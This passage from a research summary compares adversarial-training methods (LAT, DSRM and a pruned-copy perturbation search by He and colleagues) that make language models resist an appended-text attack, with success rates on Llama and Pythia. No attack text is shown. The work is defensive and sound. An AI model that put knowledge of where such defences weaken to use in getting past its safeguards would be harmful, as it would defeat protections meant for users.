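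An eight-step search accounts for about two thirds of LAT's computation. Removing it would therefore make training about three times as fast. But DSRM roughly tripled BERT's training time, so its extra passes could cancel much of that speedup in larger models.

The new method of He and colleagues still searches for perturbations, but with less computation. It runs the search on a smaller copy of the model, made by deleting the least important quarter of the neurons in certain layers, and applies the resulting perturbations to the full model. It also trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. Together, these changes reduce computation by an average of 30% compared with LAT, but leave the model somewhat less robust. On Llama, the appended-text attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% for LAT.

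They also tested how many neurons could be deleted from the copy of the model used to search for perturbations. On Pythia, the appended-text attack succeeded 26% of the time when the search used the whole model and 33% when it used the copy with a quarter of the neurons deleted. With half deleted, the perturbations no longer worked well on the full model, and attack success rose to 89%, close to the 97% for a model with no defence.
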